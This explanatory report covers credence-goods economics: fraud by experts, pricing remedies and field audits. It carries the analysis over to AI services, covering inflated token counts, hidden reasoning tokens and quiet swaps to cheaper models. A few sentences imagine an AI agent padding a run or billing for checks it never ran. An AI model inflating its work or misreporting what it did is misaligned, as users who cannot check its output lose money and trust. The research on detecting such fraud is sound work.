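# Credence goods: how markets handle sellers who know more than buyers, and whether the remedies carry over to AI

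## What a credence good is and how its seller can cheat

A credence good is a good or service whose buyer cannot judge, even after using it, whether it was the one he needed. Medical treatment, car repair and legal advice are the usual examples. In each, the same person diagnoses the problem and sells the remedy, so she knows more than her customer and can profit from that advantage. Economists have studied such markets since the early 1970s, and people have developed many defences against dishonest experts, including price rules, liability, professional licences and second opinions. A newer question is whether those defences would also work on an AI system that knows more than its user.

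One of the simplest defences against a dishonest mechanic is to ask for the old part back after a replacement, advice that *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) uses to introduce the subject. A mechanic who has to produce the old part will find it hard to bill for a replacement that never happened. If the owner can also see that the part was worn out, he learns that the work was necessary. Many owners can't tell, and driving the car won't help them, because brake shoes changed too early work just as well as brake shoes changed on time (Emons, 1997, *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*). The advice therefore stops unnecessary work only when the customer knows something about cars. It does nothing to prevent a repair too slight to cure the fault, though the customer will usually discover that when the car breaks down again.

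### Search, experience and credence qualities

The idea of a credence good extends a classification that the economist Phillip Nelson proposed in 1970. Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, restates it as a distinction between "search qualities", which a buyer can determine by inspection before he buys, and "experience qualities", which he cannot. The style of a dress is a search quality, and the taste of a brand of canned tuna is an experience quality. Nelson cared about the difference because it determines how much power a buyer has over a seller who exaggerates. If a seller makes a false claim about a dress, the buyer finds out in the shop and has wasted only a trip. A false claim about the tuna can fool him into buying it once, and then his main recourse is to stop buying that brand.

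Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, where neither defense works well because the buyer still can't judge what he bought after the purchase. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, explain that the customer can typically tell afterwards whether the service was enough to solve his problem, but not whether it was necessary. This happens because the seller has expertise that the customer lacks, and because it is cheaper for one person to do both the diagnosis and the repair than to split them between two. A mechanic who has taken a gearbox apart to find the fault might as well fix it while it is open. Without that saving, the customer could buy the diagnosis from someone who had nothing to gain from the repair.

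Nelson wrote about qualities more than about goods, and a single purchase can have qualities of every kind. A car owner can compare the hourly rates of two garages before he hands over his keys. He learns whether the car runs when he drives it home. He may never learn whether it needed a new clutch or only an adjustment. Calling car repair a credence good means that the clutch question matters a great deal to what he pays and what he gets.

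Credence goods also differ from experience goods in that quality beyond what the buyer needs adds nothing to his satisfaction. A drinker gets more from a better wine, but a car that only needed oil runs no better with a new engine. A drinker who knows how good each wine is can also choose from a wine list, while a car owner cannot choose from even an accurate list of a garage's prices because he does not know what is wrong with his car.

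### Two meanings of the term

Economists use "credence good" in two senses, which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) separate in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. In the car-repair sense, the buyer does not know what he needs, but he does observe how he fares afterwards: the car runs or it doesn't. In the other sense the buyer knows perfectly well what he wants and can never observe whether he got it. Organic food is the standard case, along with tuna from boats that spare dolphins and electricity from low-emission plants. A shopper who wants organic tomatoes needs nobody to diagnose him, and no amount of eating will tell him how the farmer grew them. (Nelson's can of tuna therefore has a credence quality too, if the buyer cares about dolphins.)

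From here on, this report uses "credence good" in the car-repair sense. The two senses call for different remedies. A second opinion helps someone who doesn't know what he needs, but the tomato shopper already knows. A rule that makes sellers pay when the product fails helps the car owner, who notices the failure, but does little for the shopper unless somebody inspects the farm. The organic-food sense therefore matters most for certification, where labels cover qualities that buyers can't see. It also matters for AI answers that users never learn are right or wrong.

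### Undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging

Suppose that a buyer's problem is either minor or major. A cheap remedy cures only the minor problem, while an expensive remedy cures both. Let v stand for what a solved problem is worth to the buyer, and let an unsolved one be worth nothing. Dulleck and Kerschbamer set out the possibilities by what the buyer needs and what he gets:

| | Needs the cheap remedy | Needs the expensive remedy |
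|---|---|---|
| Gets the cheap remedy | v | 0 (undertreatment) |
| Gets the expensive remedy | v (overtreatment) | v |

Undertreatment is supplying a remedy too weak to solve the problem. Overtreatment is supplying a costlier remedy than the problem requires, when the extra cost exceeds any extra benefit. In the third fraud, overcharging, the seller supplies the cheap remedy and charges for the expensive one. Overcharging has no cell of its own because it concerns the bill. The seller can also combine undertreatment with overcharging by giving the cheap remedy to a buyer with a major problem and billing him for the expensive one, so he overpays and his car still doesn't start.

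In three of the four cells, the buyer ends up with a working car and cannot tell from that whether he needed what he paid for. The problem persists only when he needed the expensive remedy and got the cheap one. He can then work out both facts, so undertreatment is the only fraud he can detect from the result.

Even that is less certain outside the table, which assumes that a sufficient remedy always works. Some remedies fail through bad luck, and some problems are new. In Emons's example, a wisdom tooth starts to hurt although it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, so the toothache does not prove that the dentist neglected anything. A patient may also know that his treatment failed but be unable to prove it in court.

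The frauds are connected, because a seller who can't commit one of them may turn to another. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show this by imagining that they own a garage. To illustrate their argument with invented figures, suppose a cheap repair costs the garage 50 and sells for 100, while an expensive repair costs 300 and sells for 400. A customer arrives with a minor fault, can't see what the mechanic does, and pays only if the car works. An honest repair earns the garage 50. Overtreating the customer by doing the expensive repair earns 100. Overcharging, by doing the cheap repair and billing for the expensive one, earns 350, so a garage that can overcharge has no reason to overtreat.

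Suppose the customer now asks for his old parts. The mechanic can no longer bill for a replacement she didn't make, but the garage earns 50 on the honest repair and 100 on the unnecessary one, so she does the unnecessary one. The customer still pays 400, which is 300 more than he should. The garage kept all of that 300 when she overcharged him, but it keeps only 50 when she overtreats him, because the other 250 goes on parts and labour that nobody needed. On these figures, asking for the old part doesn't help a customer who can't judge its condition, and it leaves the economy as a whole worse off. The mechanic would have no reason to do the wrong repair if the garage earned the same on both, and the theory of honest pricing starts from that condition.

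Overcharging can still do harm. At the time of sale, it only moves money from the buyer to the seller, but people who have paid too much for past repairs or check-ups may put off the next ones, so some problems worth treating go untreated.

### How credence goods differ from used cars

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the best-known account of sellers who know more than buyers, but it deals with a different problem from credence goods. It describes the used-car market, where an owner knows from months of driving whether his car is good or a "lemon" (American slang for a bad car). Buyers can't tell which is which, so both kinds sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars on sale.

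In Akerlof's example, the process destroys the whole market. Car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so both would gain from a sale at a price between those values. At a price p, however, only owners whose cars are worth p or less to them will sell. The average car on offer then has quality p/2, which is worth only three-quarters of p to a buyer, so nobody will pay p. Since the same is true at every price, no cars are sold.

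A used-car buyer knows he wants a car that works, and he finds out in time whether he got one. The seller hides a fact about the car, whereas a mechanic or a doctor hides a fact about what the customer needs, and a satisfactory result doesn't reveal it. A patient who lost a healthy appendix feels fine and has nothing to complain about. Akerlof's car owner also cannot change his car and only decides whether to offer it, while an expert seller examines the problem and then chooses what to supply. So lemons tend to shrink a market, while a market for credence goods can stay busy for years as satisfied customers overpay. Dulleck and colleagues note, however, that fear of overcharging might drive customers away and cause the kind of breakdown Akerlof described.

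### The model and its four assumptions

Most of the theory that bears on remedies fits into a small model by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, who later tested it in the laboratory with Sutter. Each buyer knows that he has a problem, and that it is major with probability h and otherwise minor, but he doesn't know which. The cheap treatment costs the seller c_L and the expensive one c_H. Their prices are p_L and p_H, and the markup on each is its price minus its cost. Every visit to an expert also costs the buyer d, the diagnosis cost, which includes his time and trouble as well as money. He bears it whether or not he accepts the treatment, so a buyer who consults three experts bears a diagnosis cost of 3d.

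Sellers first post their prices, and the buyer, having seen them, either picks a seller or stays at home. The seller he picks examines the problem, learns whether it is major, and recommends a remedy. She then treats him and sends the bill. If he pays a price p, he ends up with v − p − d if the remedy works and −p − d if it doesn't. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that v is greater than c_H + d, so even a major problem is worth treating. They also assume that a seller who earns the same from either remedy supplies the right one.

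Four further assumptions do most of the work:

- Similar customers: every buyer has the same h and the same v.
- Commitment: once the seller has made a recommendation, the buyer goes through with a treatment from her, as he more or less must when his engine is lying in pieces on her floor.
- Liability: the seller cannot supply the cheap remedy to a buyer who needs the expensive one.
- Verifiability: the seller cannot charge for the expensive remedy after supplying the cheap one, because the buyer can observe and prove which he received.

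Liability rules out undertreatment but not overtreatment or overcharging. Verifiability rules out only overcharging. The old brake shoes, for example, let a customer verify that they were replaced, but not whether they were worn. Even with both liability and verifiability, a seller can still overtreat. Overtreatment is the hardest fraud to forbid because the victim's problem is solved and the bill is accurate, so any protection has to come from the seller's incentives. In the model, the right prices provide that protection when customers are similar and committed and either liability or verifiability holds.

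### When an AI answer is a credence good

Dulleck and colleagues list the provision of software programs among their prime examples of credence goods, next to repairs and medical treatment. An answer from an AI system fits the definition for the same reasons if the user can't diagnose his problem and relies on the system both to work out what is wrong and to supply the remedy. For example, a tenant who describes a dispute with his landlord and gets back a plan of action will see whether the dispute goes away, but not whether a two-line email would have been enough.

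Each of these frauds has a counterpart in AI services. An AI contract review that misses the one dangerous clause is undertreatment. A long, expensive run by an AI agent on a question that a short reply would have settled is overtreatment. Billing for checks the system never ran is overcharging. Whether an AI system, or the company that sells it, has any reason to do these things is a separate question. In the economic model, the expert always diagnoses correctly, so any wrong treatment is deliberate. An AI system can also be wrong by mistake, and a user who can't detect fraud can't detect a mistake either.

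Much of what AI systems produce is not a credence good. If a user asks for a program and the code visibly fails to run, he knows at once that it is no use and can ask again or go elsewhere. Whether the code runs is therefore an experience quality, or a search quality if he tests it before he pays. Code that does run is a more mixed case. The user may not know whether the job required rewriting the whole module, which is the same problem as in the new-engine example. The code may also contain a security hole, a form of undertreatment that can go unnoticed for years, at least until it causes damage.

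Whether something is a credence good also depends on what the buyer knows. Dulleck and Kerschbamer say that patients with medical training may have no credence problem, because they can make the diagnosis themselves. An experienced programmer who reads through a hundred lines of generated code is in much the same position, but a novice isn't. As AI systems take on work that fewer of their users could do themselves, more of their output becomes a credence good, even if its quality doesn't change.

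Requests for information are closer to the organic tomatoes. Someone who asks for a summary of an archive he will never read knows he wants an accurate one, but he may never find out whether he got it, since nothing like a car breakdown will alert him to a mistake. He needs someone who can check the summary against the archive, or some reason to trust how the system produced it.

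## When posted prices are enough to keep a seller honest

The garage in the earlier example earned 50 on a cheap repair and 100 on an expensive one, so the mechanic gained by doing unnecessary work. If the garage cut the price of the expensive repair from 400 to 350, it would earn 50 on either repair, and the mechanic could diagnose honestly without losing money. Dulleck and Kerschbamer argue that sellers will choose such prices without a regulator, because customers can work out from a price list what the seller would like to sell them.

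Suppose customers are similar and committed, and a solved problem is worth v = 10 to each of them. The cheap remedy costs the seller c_L = 2 and the expensive one c_H = 6. Half of all problems are major (h = 0.5), and diagnosis is free (d = 0). An honest seller then spends an average of 4 per customer to create a value of 10, and the price determines how she and the buyer share the gain of 6.

### Equal markups when buyers can verify the remedy

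Suppose first that verifiability holds and liability doesn't. The seller must bill for the remedy she supplied, but she loses nothing if it fails. She therefore sells the remedy with the larger markup, regardless of which one the buyer needs.

| Prices (cheap, expensive) | Markups | What she sells | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 8 | 1, 2 | Always the expensive remedy | 2 | 2 | 4 |
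| 4, 7 | 2, 1 | Always the cheap remedy | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3, 7 | 1, 1 | The right remedy | 5 | 1 | 6 |

At prices of 3 and 8, half of the seller's customers get the expensive remedy when the cheap one would have worked. Each of those cases wastes 4, or 2 per customer on average. At 4 and 7, half of her customers go home with their problem unsolved. Curing each of them would have cost another 4 and created a value of 10, so the loss is 6 per case, or 3 per customer on average. At 3 and 7, she earns 1 whichever remedy she sells, so she has no reason to lie.

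A discount can therefore hurt the buyer. If the seller keeps the cheap remedy at 3 and lowers the expensive one from 7 to 6, her markups become 1 and 0, and she starts selling everyone the cheap remedy. The buyer's average gain falls from 5 to 2.

The seller herself earns more with equal markups. A buyer who knows her costs can see that a seller who charges 3 and 8 will always recommend the expensive remedy, so he expects to gain 2 by visiting her. She could offer him the same gain at prices of 6 and 10, where both markups are 4. He would still pay 8 on average, but she would earn 4 instead of 2 because she would no longer spend money on unnecessary work. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's proof uses this comparison to show that for any price list with unequal markups, the seller can find an equal-markup list that leaves the buyer just as well off and earns her more.

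Competition decides who gets the gain. Rival sellers undercut each other until the prices reach 2 and 6, where markups are zero and the buyer keeps the whole 6. A seller without rivals charges 8 and 12, which average 10, and keeps everything for herself, yet she still recommends the right remedy. (A buyer who could leave after the diagnosis would refuse to pay 12 for a cure worth 10, so the monopolist's prices depend on the commitment assumption.)

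Many garages set a standard time for each job and charge the same hourly rate for all of them, and travel agents earn similar margins on whatever they book. Dulleck and Kerschbamer read both practices as possible signs of equal markups, but the hourly rate fits that reading only when the garage is busy. A mechanic with customers waiting gives up other paid work when she prolongs a job, so she has no reason to favor one repair over another if each earns the same profit per hour. When nobody is waiting, an extra hour costs her almost nothing, and she prefers the longer job unless both jobs earn the same total profit. Dulleck and Kerschbamer therefore suggest choosing an expert with a long queue.

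### One flat price when the seller must solve the problem

If liability holds but verifiability doesn't, the seller will use the cheapest remedy that works and always bill for the expensive one, like the garage that could overcharge. If the posted prices are 3 and 7, for example, every customer pays 7.

Buyers expect this and ignore the lower price, so sellers might as well post a single price. Competition pushes that price down to 4, the average cost of an honest repair, while a monopolist can charge 10. At the competitive price, a seller makes 2 on each minor problem and loses 2 on each major one. She gains nothing from a false diagnosis, because the bill is the same whatever she finds.

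One weakness is that a seller loses money on major problems, so she would like to turn those customers away. The model rules this out by assuming that a seller who agrees to diagnose also agrees to treat. If she can refuse, the competitive price rises from 4 to 6, which is enough to cover the cost of treating a major problem. Customers with minor problems may also resent paying for other people's major ones, and if they can cheaply visit several experts, they will look for one who treats only minor problems at a lower price.

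Flat prices cause further trouble when the customer's behaviour affects the cost. Dulleck and Kerschbamer discuss a model by the economist Curtis Taylor in which an owner can prevent expensive damage through regular maintenance. If he pays the same price however bad the damage is, he has little reason to do the maintenance.

### Both safeguards, or neither

When liability and verifiability both apply, overtreatment is the only remaining problem, and the markups no longer have to be equal. The seller only has to make at least as much profit on the cheap remedy as on the expensive one. In the example, competing sellers could charge 2 and 6, 3 and 5, or 4 for either remedy, since each pair averages 4 and none rewards unnecessary work.

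Taxi rides come close to this case. The meter records the distance and the passenger pays on arrival, so the driver can't bill for kilometres she didn't drive or leave him halfway. She can still take a detour, but the fixed charge at the start of each ride gives her a reason to finish quickly and find another passenger. On a quiet night there may be no other passenger, so the detour pays again. A fixed fare to the airport avoids that problem because a longer route earns her nothing extra.

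If neither safeguard holds, the seller gives everyone the cheap remedy and bills for the expensive one. Buyers foresee this and will pay no more than the cheap remedy is worth to them on average. With the original numbers, the cheap remedy cures half of the buyers, so it is worth 5 on average, and competition brings its price down to 2. Trade continues because the average buyer still gains 3, though he would gain 6 from honest treatment.

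With slightly different numbers the market collapses, as Akerlof's used-car market does. Suppose a solved problem is worth 9 and 80% of problems are major. The cheap remedy now cures one buyer in five, so it is worth 1.8 on average but costs the seller 2, and no price suits both sides. Honest treatment would cost 5.2 on average and leave a gain of 3.8, but no seller can persuade buyers that they will be treated honestly.

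### How much the result asks of buyers and sellers

Equal markups reassure a buyer only if he knows the seller's costs. Suppose the cheap remedy costs 2 and the expensive one costs 5, but the buyer believes the expensive one costs 6. If the seller charges 3 and 7, the buyer sees equal markups and trusts her. But she earns 1 on the cheap remedy and 2 on the expensive one, so she always sells the expensive one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede in a footnote that assuming buyers know costs is very strong, but they keep the assumption because their results for verifiable treatments depend on it. With a flat price, the buyer only has to see that there is one price and be confident that the seller must solve his problem.

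The model also assumes that a seller acts honestly when she earns the same either way, as she does at equal markups. Dulleck and Kerschbamer defend this assumption by noting that slight guilt about giving the wrong treatment would have the same effect. That seems reasonable if diagnosis takes no effort. But if a mechanic has to spend an hour under the car to find the fault, and customers can't tell whether she did, she earns just as much by guessing. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention this kind of hidden effort but leave it out of their model.

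Customers may also reject the prices that would keep a seller honest. Suppose a car needs either a new fuse or a new engine, and the garage has spare capacity. If the garage earns 500 on the engine, it must also earn 500 on the fuse, or it will gain by recommending the wrong repair. Most drivers would think that profit on a fuse was outrageous and tell their friends. Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest this is one reason people fear unnecessary repairs even when they can verify the work and refuse to pay if the car doesn't run, although their theory predicts no fraud in that case. The theory also treats the two safeguards as equally effective, but in laboratory experiments Dulleck and colleagues found that liability, the right not to pay for a failed repair, had a much larger effect than verifiability.

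### How a seller with market power treats customers differently

Dulleck and Kerschbamer acknowledge that real customers differ. In their model, these differences do little harm when sellers compete and customers can verify the remedy, because prices stay close to costs for everyone. The differences matter when a seller has market power, perhaps because hers is the only garage in town or all the others are full.

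A version of their argument with two groups of customers uses the same costs as before, and a solved problem is again worth 10. Half of the customers have a one-in-five chance of a major problem, and the other half have a four-in-five chance. Each customer knows his own chance, but the seller can't tell the groups apart. Honest treatment costs her an average of 2.8 for a low-risk customer and 5.2 for a high-risk one, so low-risk customers will accept an average markup of up to 7.2 and high-risk customers up to 4.8.

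If the seller can post only one price list, she does best with a markup of 4.8 on both remedies. Everyone comes and gets the right treatment, and she earns 4.8 per customer. A markup of 7.2 would drive away the high-risk half, reducing her average to 3.6 when those lost customers are counted.

She can earn more by offering two price lists. The first offers honest treatment at a markup of 7.2. The second charges 10 for the expensive remedy and gives her a larger markup on it than on the cheap one, so everyone who picks that list gets the expensive remedy whatever the diagnosis. High-risk customers find the first list too expensive and choose the second. She earns 7.2 from each customer on the first list and 4 from each on the second, or 5.6 on average. One in five high-risk customers gets the expensive remedy for a minor problem.

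The seller would waste less by giving the high-risk group honest treatment at a lower markup, but low-risk customers would then choose that price list too, and the poor advice keeps them away from it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer see something similar in computer retail, where some buyers go to a warehouse with a narrow range and low prices while others pay a specialist dealer for advice. They also report that if customers differ in how much they value a solution rather than in their risk, some get too little treatment instead of too much.

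### Paying for AI by the token

Businesses that build large language models (LLMs) into their own software usually pay the provider by the token, a unit of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The price list is public, but the markups on long and short answers aren't equal. If a provider earns a fixed profit on each token, an answer of 1,000 tokens, the expensive remedy in this case, earns ten times as much as one of 100. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model would suggest a fixed fee per answer with tokens sold at cost, like a taxi fare with most of the profit in the starting charge. Their point about queues also applies. A provider whose computers are all busy loses other business when an answer runs long, so it has less reason to pad answers than one with idle machines. Customers can't judge any of this unless they know the provider's costs and how busy it is.

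A customer who pays per token may not be able to check the number of tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same text can be divided into tokens in several ways. A model might produce the word "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", while the provider reports four: "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer gets the same word and pays twice as much. Per-token pricing rewards this overcharging because revenue depends on a number that only the provider sees.

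In the credence-goods model, competition protects buyers who can verify what they received. It can make matters worse for AI customers who can't check how many tokens were used. A dishonest provider can advertise half the usual price per token and report twice as many tokens as it used. It then earns as much per answer as an honest rival, and its lower advertised price attracts more customers.

One defence is to make providers disclose how likely the model was to produce each token. Models often choose only among the likeliest candidates, so a customer could challenge a reported token that fell outside that group. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest way to split a text into tokens that would survive such a challenge is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that works in general. But a provider can overcharge without finding the longest split. The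 researchers wrote a simple program that splits some tokens further and reports the longer version only if it would survive a challenge.

Artola Velasco and colleagues tested the program on answers to 600 prompts from a public chatbot platform. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, it raised the bill by up to 11.2% when the model sampled from candidates covering 99% of the probability. The figure fell to 1.8% at a limit of 95% and to 0.28% at 90%. The extra revenue exceeded the cost of running the program over a wide range of profit margins. The program worked at settings that make a model's output more varied, such as those used for creative writing. Disclosure would therefore reduce the fraud substantially but leave it profitable. These figures measure what a provider could gain and aren't evidence that any provider has overcharged. Providers also have contracts and reputations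 to protect, but Artola Velasco and colleagues argue that companies in other credence-goods markets have cheated despite both, such as the carmakers that falsified emissions data.

The proposed remedy is to charge by the character. A pricing rule that keeps the provider honest must give the same total however a text is divided, even into single characters, so the price of a text must equal the sum of the prices of its characters. To keep its average profit, a provider multiplies its price per token by the average number of tokens per character. If a token averages four characters, each character costs roughly a quarter as much as a token.

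Profit would then vary from answer to answer. For the small Llama model, a provider with a 20% margin under token pricing would still make money on 92.4% of answers. It would lose money on text that breaks into unusually short tokens, often text in languages other than English.

Customers can count characters, so this rule lets them verify the length of the text. It doesn't stop the provider from making the model wordier, as Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge. Charging by the character therefore stops overcharging but not overtreatment, much like asking a mechanic for the old part.

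Counting characters also fails when the customer can't see the text. Many current models produce long reasoning before they answer, and providers commonly show the customer only a summary of it. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation, which states that these unseen tokens are billed as output, and gives an example of one request that used 2,624 of them. According to *CoIn* (2025), reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one, so most of what the customer pays for can be text he never sees.

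*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) uses the term "token inflation" for adding hidden tokens to raise the bill without necessarily improving the answer. It covers both overcharging, when a provider reports tokens the model never produced, and overtreatment, when the provider makes the model reason longer than the question requires. An accurate token count would expose overcharging, but to detect overtreatment an outsider would have to know how much reasoning the question needed. Researchers have proposed several audits of hidden tokens. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three and concluded that no audit can guarantee an honest bill if the provider supplies the evidence.

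### Paying for one model and getting another

A provider can also report every token correctly but run a cheaper model than the one the customer chose. This could be a smaller model or a "quantized" copy of the right one, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save computing power. The cheaper model may answer an easy question just as well, in which case the customer has only overpaid. With a hard question, he may pay full price for a bad answer, which combines overcharging with undertreatment.

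*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined whether customers could detect such a switch. The researchers made the substitutions themselves, so their results don't show how often providers cheat. First they trained programs to recognise models by their writing style. Earlier researchers had used this method to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger and smaller models from the same series with around 80%. When their own programs had to tell a model from its quantized copy, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

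Asking the model what it is didn't help much either. The answers often included the name of the model's family, but they gave details such as its size correctly less than 5% of the time. The provider could also use a hidden instruction to make the model identify itself as something else.

Comparing many answers statistically worked better for one large model, as long as every answer came from the quantized copy. When only 20% did, the test raised an alarm about as often as it would have for an honest provider. Standard exams for AI models were hardly more useful. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 78.17% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and its quantized copy scored 77.84%. A provider could also recognise the exam questions and send only those to the genuine model.

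The strongest software test compares the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens with those from a trusted copy. It works only if the provider releases the probabilities and the customer has such a copy, which he can't get if the model is proprietary. Differences in hardware and software also change the probabilities a little, so a mismatch doesn't prove fraud.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a low-cost test of whether services that pass requests on to other companies' models use the models they claim to, and evaluates it on 16 models from 10 families. The test also covers services that substitute another model for only some requests, and is meant to estimate the share of requests affected.

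Cai and colleagues see more promise in secure hardware, which can certify which model is running. In their trial with a small model, this slowed a server handling 64 requests at once by less than 3%, from 971 tokens per second to 943. With a single request the slowdown was about 15%. The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider, and the provider has to agree to install the system. If it does, the customer has something close to the verifiability that the equal-markup result requires, though he still won't know whether he needed the expensive model.

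### Flat subscriptions

A flat monthly subscription removes the reward for long answers, because extra tokens cost the provider money and bring in no revenue. The provider also gains nothing by inflating the token count, since the bill doesn't depend on it.

In the credence-goods model, a flat price keeps the seller honest only if she is required to solve the buyer's problem. Otherwise she supplies the cheap remedy to everyone. For an AI company, the cheap remedy would be a smaller model, or less reasoning on a hard question. A subscriber might notice a failed answer and cancel, but he can't react to an error he never discovers. This is a prediction from the credence-goods model, not a finding about how AI companies behave.

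American health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which provide medical care to members for a fixed fee, are a human example of the same arrangement. Dulleck and Kerschbamer expect an HMO to choose the cheapest treatment that works, and so to cost less than ordinary insurance, under which neither doctor nor patient has much reason to economise. Patients have complained that HMOs give them cheap treatment when they need something more expensive. These complaints don't prove that HMOs undertreat, because an HMO that never undertreated anyone would still prescribe cheap treatments more often than doctors under ordinary insurance, and some patients would object. But HMOs have also sought, and sometimes obtained, legal protection from liability, which weakens the condition that makes a flat price safe for the buyer.

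## How often expert sellers cheat

A patient's complaint that his HMO undertreated him is weak evidence unless somebody knows what treatment he needed. Researchers therefore measure cheating with covert audits, posing as customers with a problem whose correct remedy they already know.

### How a covert audit works

The investigators damage a machine in a known way, or find a patient whose condition several specialists have already examined. They then take the same problem to many sellers, who believe they are dealing with an ordinary customer. Usually the investigators also vary one feature of the visit at random across sellers, such as whether the customer mentions that an insurer will pay. Finally, they compare each seller's recommendation and bill with the correct ones.

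Audit studies need to randomly vary what sellers are told because a wrong recommendation doesn't prove fraud. A seller who recommends an unnecessary repair may be lying or may have misread the problem. But if sellers recommend more when they hear that an insurer is involved, incompetence is a poor explanation, because incompetent sellers are equally likely to be in the group that hears this and the group that doesn't. Audits therefore give better evidence about what makes sellers cheat than about how many of them do.

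Kerschbamer and Sutter's (2017) survey of laboratory and field experiments on credence goods describes an experiment by Lu in Chinese hospitals. Lu varied whether doctors were told that the patient was insured and whether they expected him to buy his drugs from them. Doctors who stood to profit wrote prescriptions that cost 43% more for insured patients than for uninsured ones. Doctors who had nothing to gain treated both groups alike, so the expensive prescriptions weren't just a response to what insured patients could afford.

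### Taxis and computer repairs

*What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) used undercover passengers to audit taxis in Athens. They took 348 rides, according to Kerschbamer and Sutter, who were both on the research team. Three passengers at a time took separate taxis from the same rank to the same destination. One named the destination in Greek, the second added in Greek that he didn't know the city, and the third said the same as the second in English. GPS recorders logged the routes, so the team could measure detours and calculate the correct fare for the distance driven.

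Drivers took longer routes with both passengers who didn't know the city than with the local. The detours added about 5% to an average ride of 13 kilometres. Drivers overcharged the English speaker on 23% of rides and the Greek speakers on 6%. Taxi tariffs are the same throughout Greece, so a Greek visitor probably knows them and a foreigner probably doesn't. Drivers may also have been more willing to cheat foreigners, which this design can't rule out. When drivers overcharged, they added about €3 to the fare, while the average detour cost less than €1. Drivers still charged foreigners the correct fare for the route on 77% of rides, though they had no reason to expect to see them again.

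*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reports that, across all passengers, 45% of drivers took at least a short detour and 11% overcharged. A short detour can be an honest choice of route, so the 45% isn't a rate of fraud.

In a later set of 400 rides in Athens, some passengers asked for a receipt, and others also said that their employer would reimburse them. Kerschbamer and Sutter report that passengers who mentioned the employer were about 17% more likely to pay too much. Drivers did not take these passengers on longer detours, so they exploited the reimbursement by inflating the bill.

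Computer repair allowed a more direct check on incompetence. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016), in *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers*, examined how repair shops treat insured customers. They bought identical refurbished computers and disabled one of the two memory modules in each, so the computers wouldn't start and displayed an error message that any repairer should recognise. Undercover customers took them to 61 shops, about a quarter of those in Austria. All the customers asked for a bill, and some said it was for their insurance.

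The average repair cost €70 when the customer didn't mention insurance and €129 when he did. A university IT department then inspected the computers to see what the shops had done. About a third of the difference came from overtreatment, which happened only to insured customers. The rest came from shops billing insured customers for about 30 minutes more working time. Replacing a memory module takes 10 to 15 minutes and most shops charge by the half-hour, so extra testing is unlikely to explain the extra time billed. In a survey, repair shops mostly attributed the higher bills to insured customers caring less about the cost. Three shops declared the computer beyond repair, so some may have been incompetent even though the fault was unmistakable.

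### Dentists

Dentistry leaves more room for honest disagreement. For *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) sent a test patient to ask Swiss dentists for treatment recommendations. He took the same X-ray to 180 randomly selected dentists, according to an earlier version of the paper. He had tooth decay that hadn't spread beyond the enamel. Under Swiss guidelines, and in the opinion of four dentists who advised the researchers, it didn't need a filling.

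Fifty of the 180 dentists, or 28%, recommended unnecessary treatment, at an average estimated cost of 535 Swiss francs. They each proposed between one and six fillings, and together they named at least 13 different teeth. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer treat all 50 recommendations as fraudulent, but the disagreement over which teeth to fill makes that doubtful, because some dentists may have misread the X-ray.

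Incentives seem to have mattered too. Each extra day a patient had to wait for an appointment reduced the chance of an unnecessary recommendation by more than one percentage point. This fits Dulleck and Kerschbamer's advice to choose an expert with a long queue, although bad dentists may also have shorter queues because patients avoid them. The number of dentists in the area made no significant difference. Dentists who displayed their prices, as Swiss rules require, gave less unnecessary advice than the 60% who didn't. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that dentists who follow one rule may be more inclined to follow others, including treatment guidelines.

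The study couldn't measure undertreatment. The researchers would have had to leave a patient who needed treatment without it while he visited one dentist after another, which they considered unethical.

### Car repairs, and the claim that half are unnecessary

In a study published in 2012, the economist Henry Schneider made 91 undercover visits to garages in a car with several prepared faults, including a loose battery cable and a missing tail-light. He asked for a thorough inspection each time. Kerschbamer and Sutter report that mechanics recommended completely unnecessary repairs on about 30% of visits and missed at least one real defect on about 80%. A garage loses a sale when it misses a defect, so careless inspection explains the 80% better than greed does.

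Schneider sometimes presented himself as a local looking for a regular garage, and sometimes as a man about to move away, with packing boxes visible in the back of the car. Mechanics gave similar recommendations and repair prices in both cases, but they charged $59.75 for the diagnosis when he seemed to be moving, compared with $37.70 when he seemed to be staying.

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer give a different figure for Schneider's study, saying that more than half of the repairs were unnecessary. The two figures may count different things, since one visit can lead to several repairs. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer add that the result agrees with an estimate that about half of all American car repairs are unnecessary.

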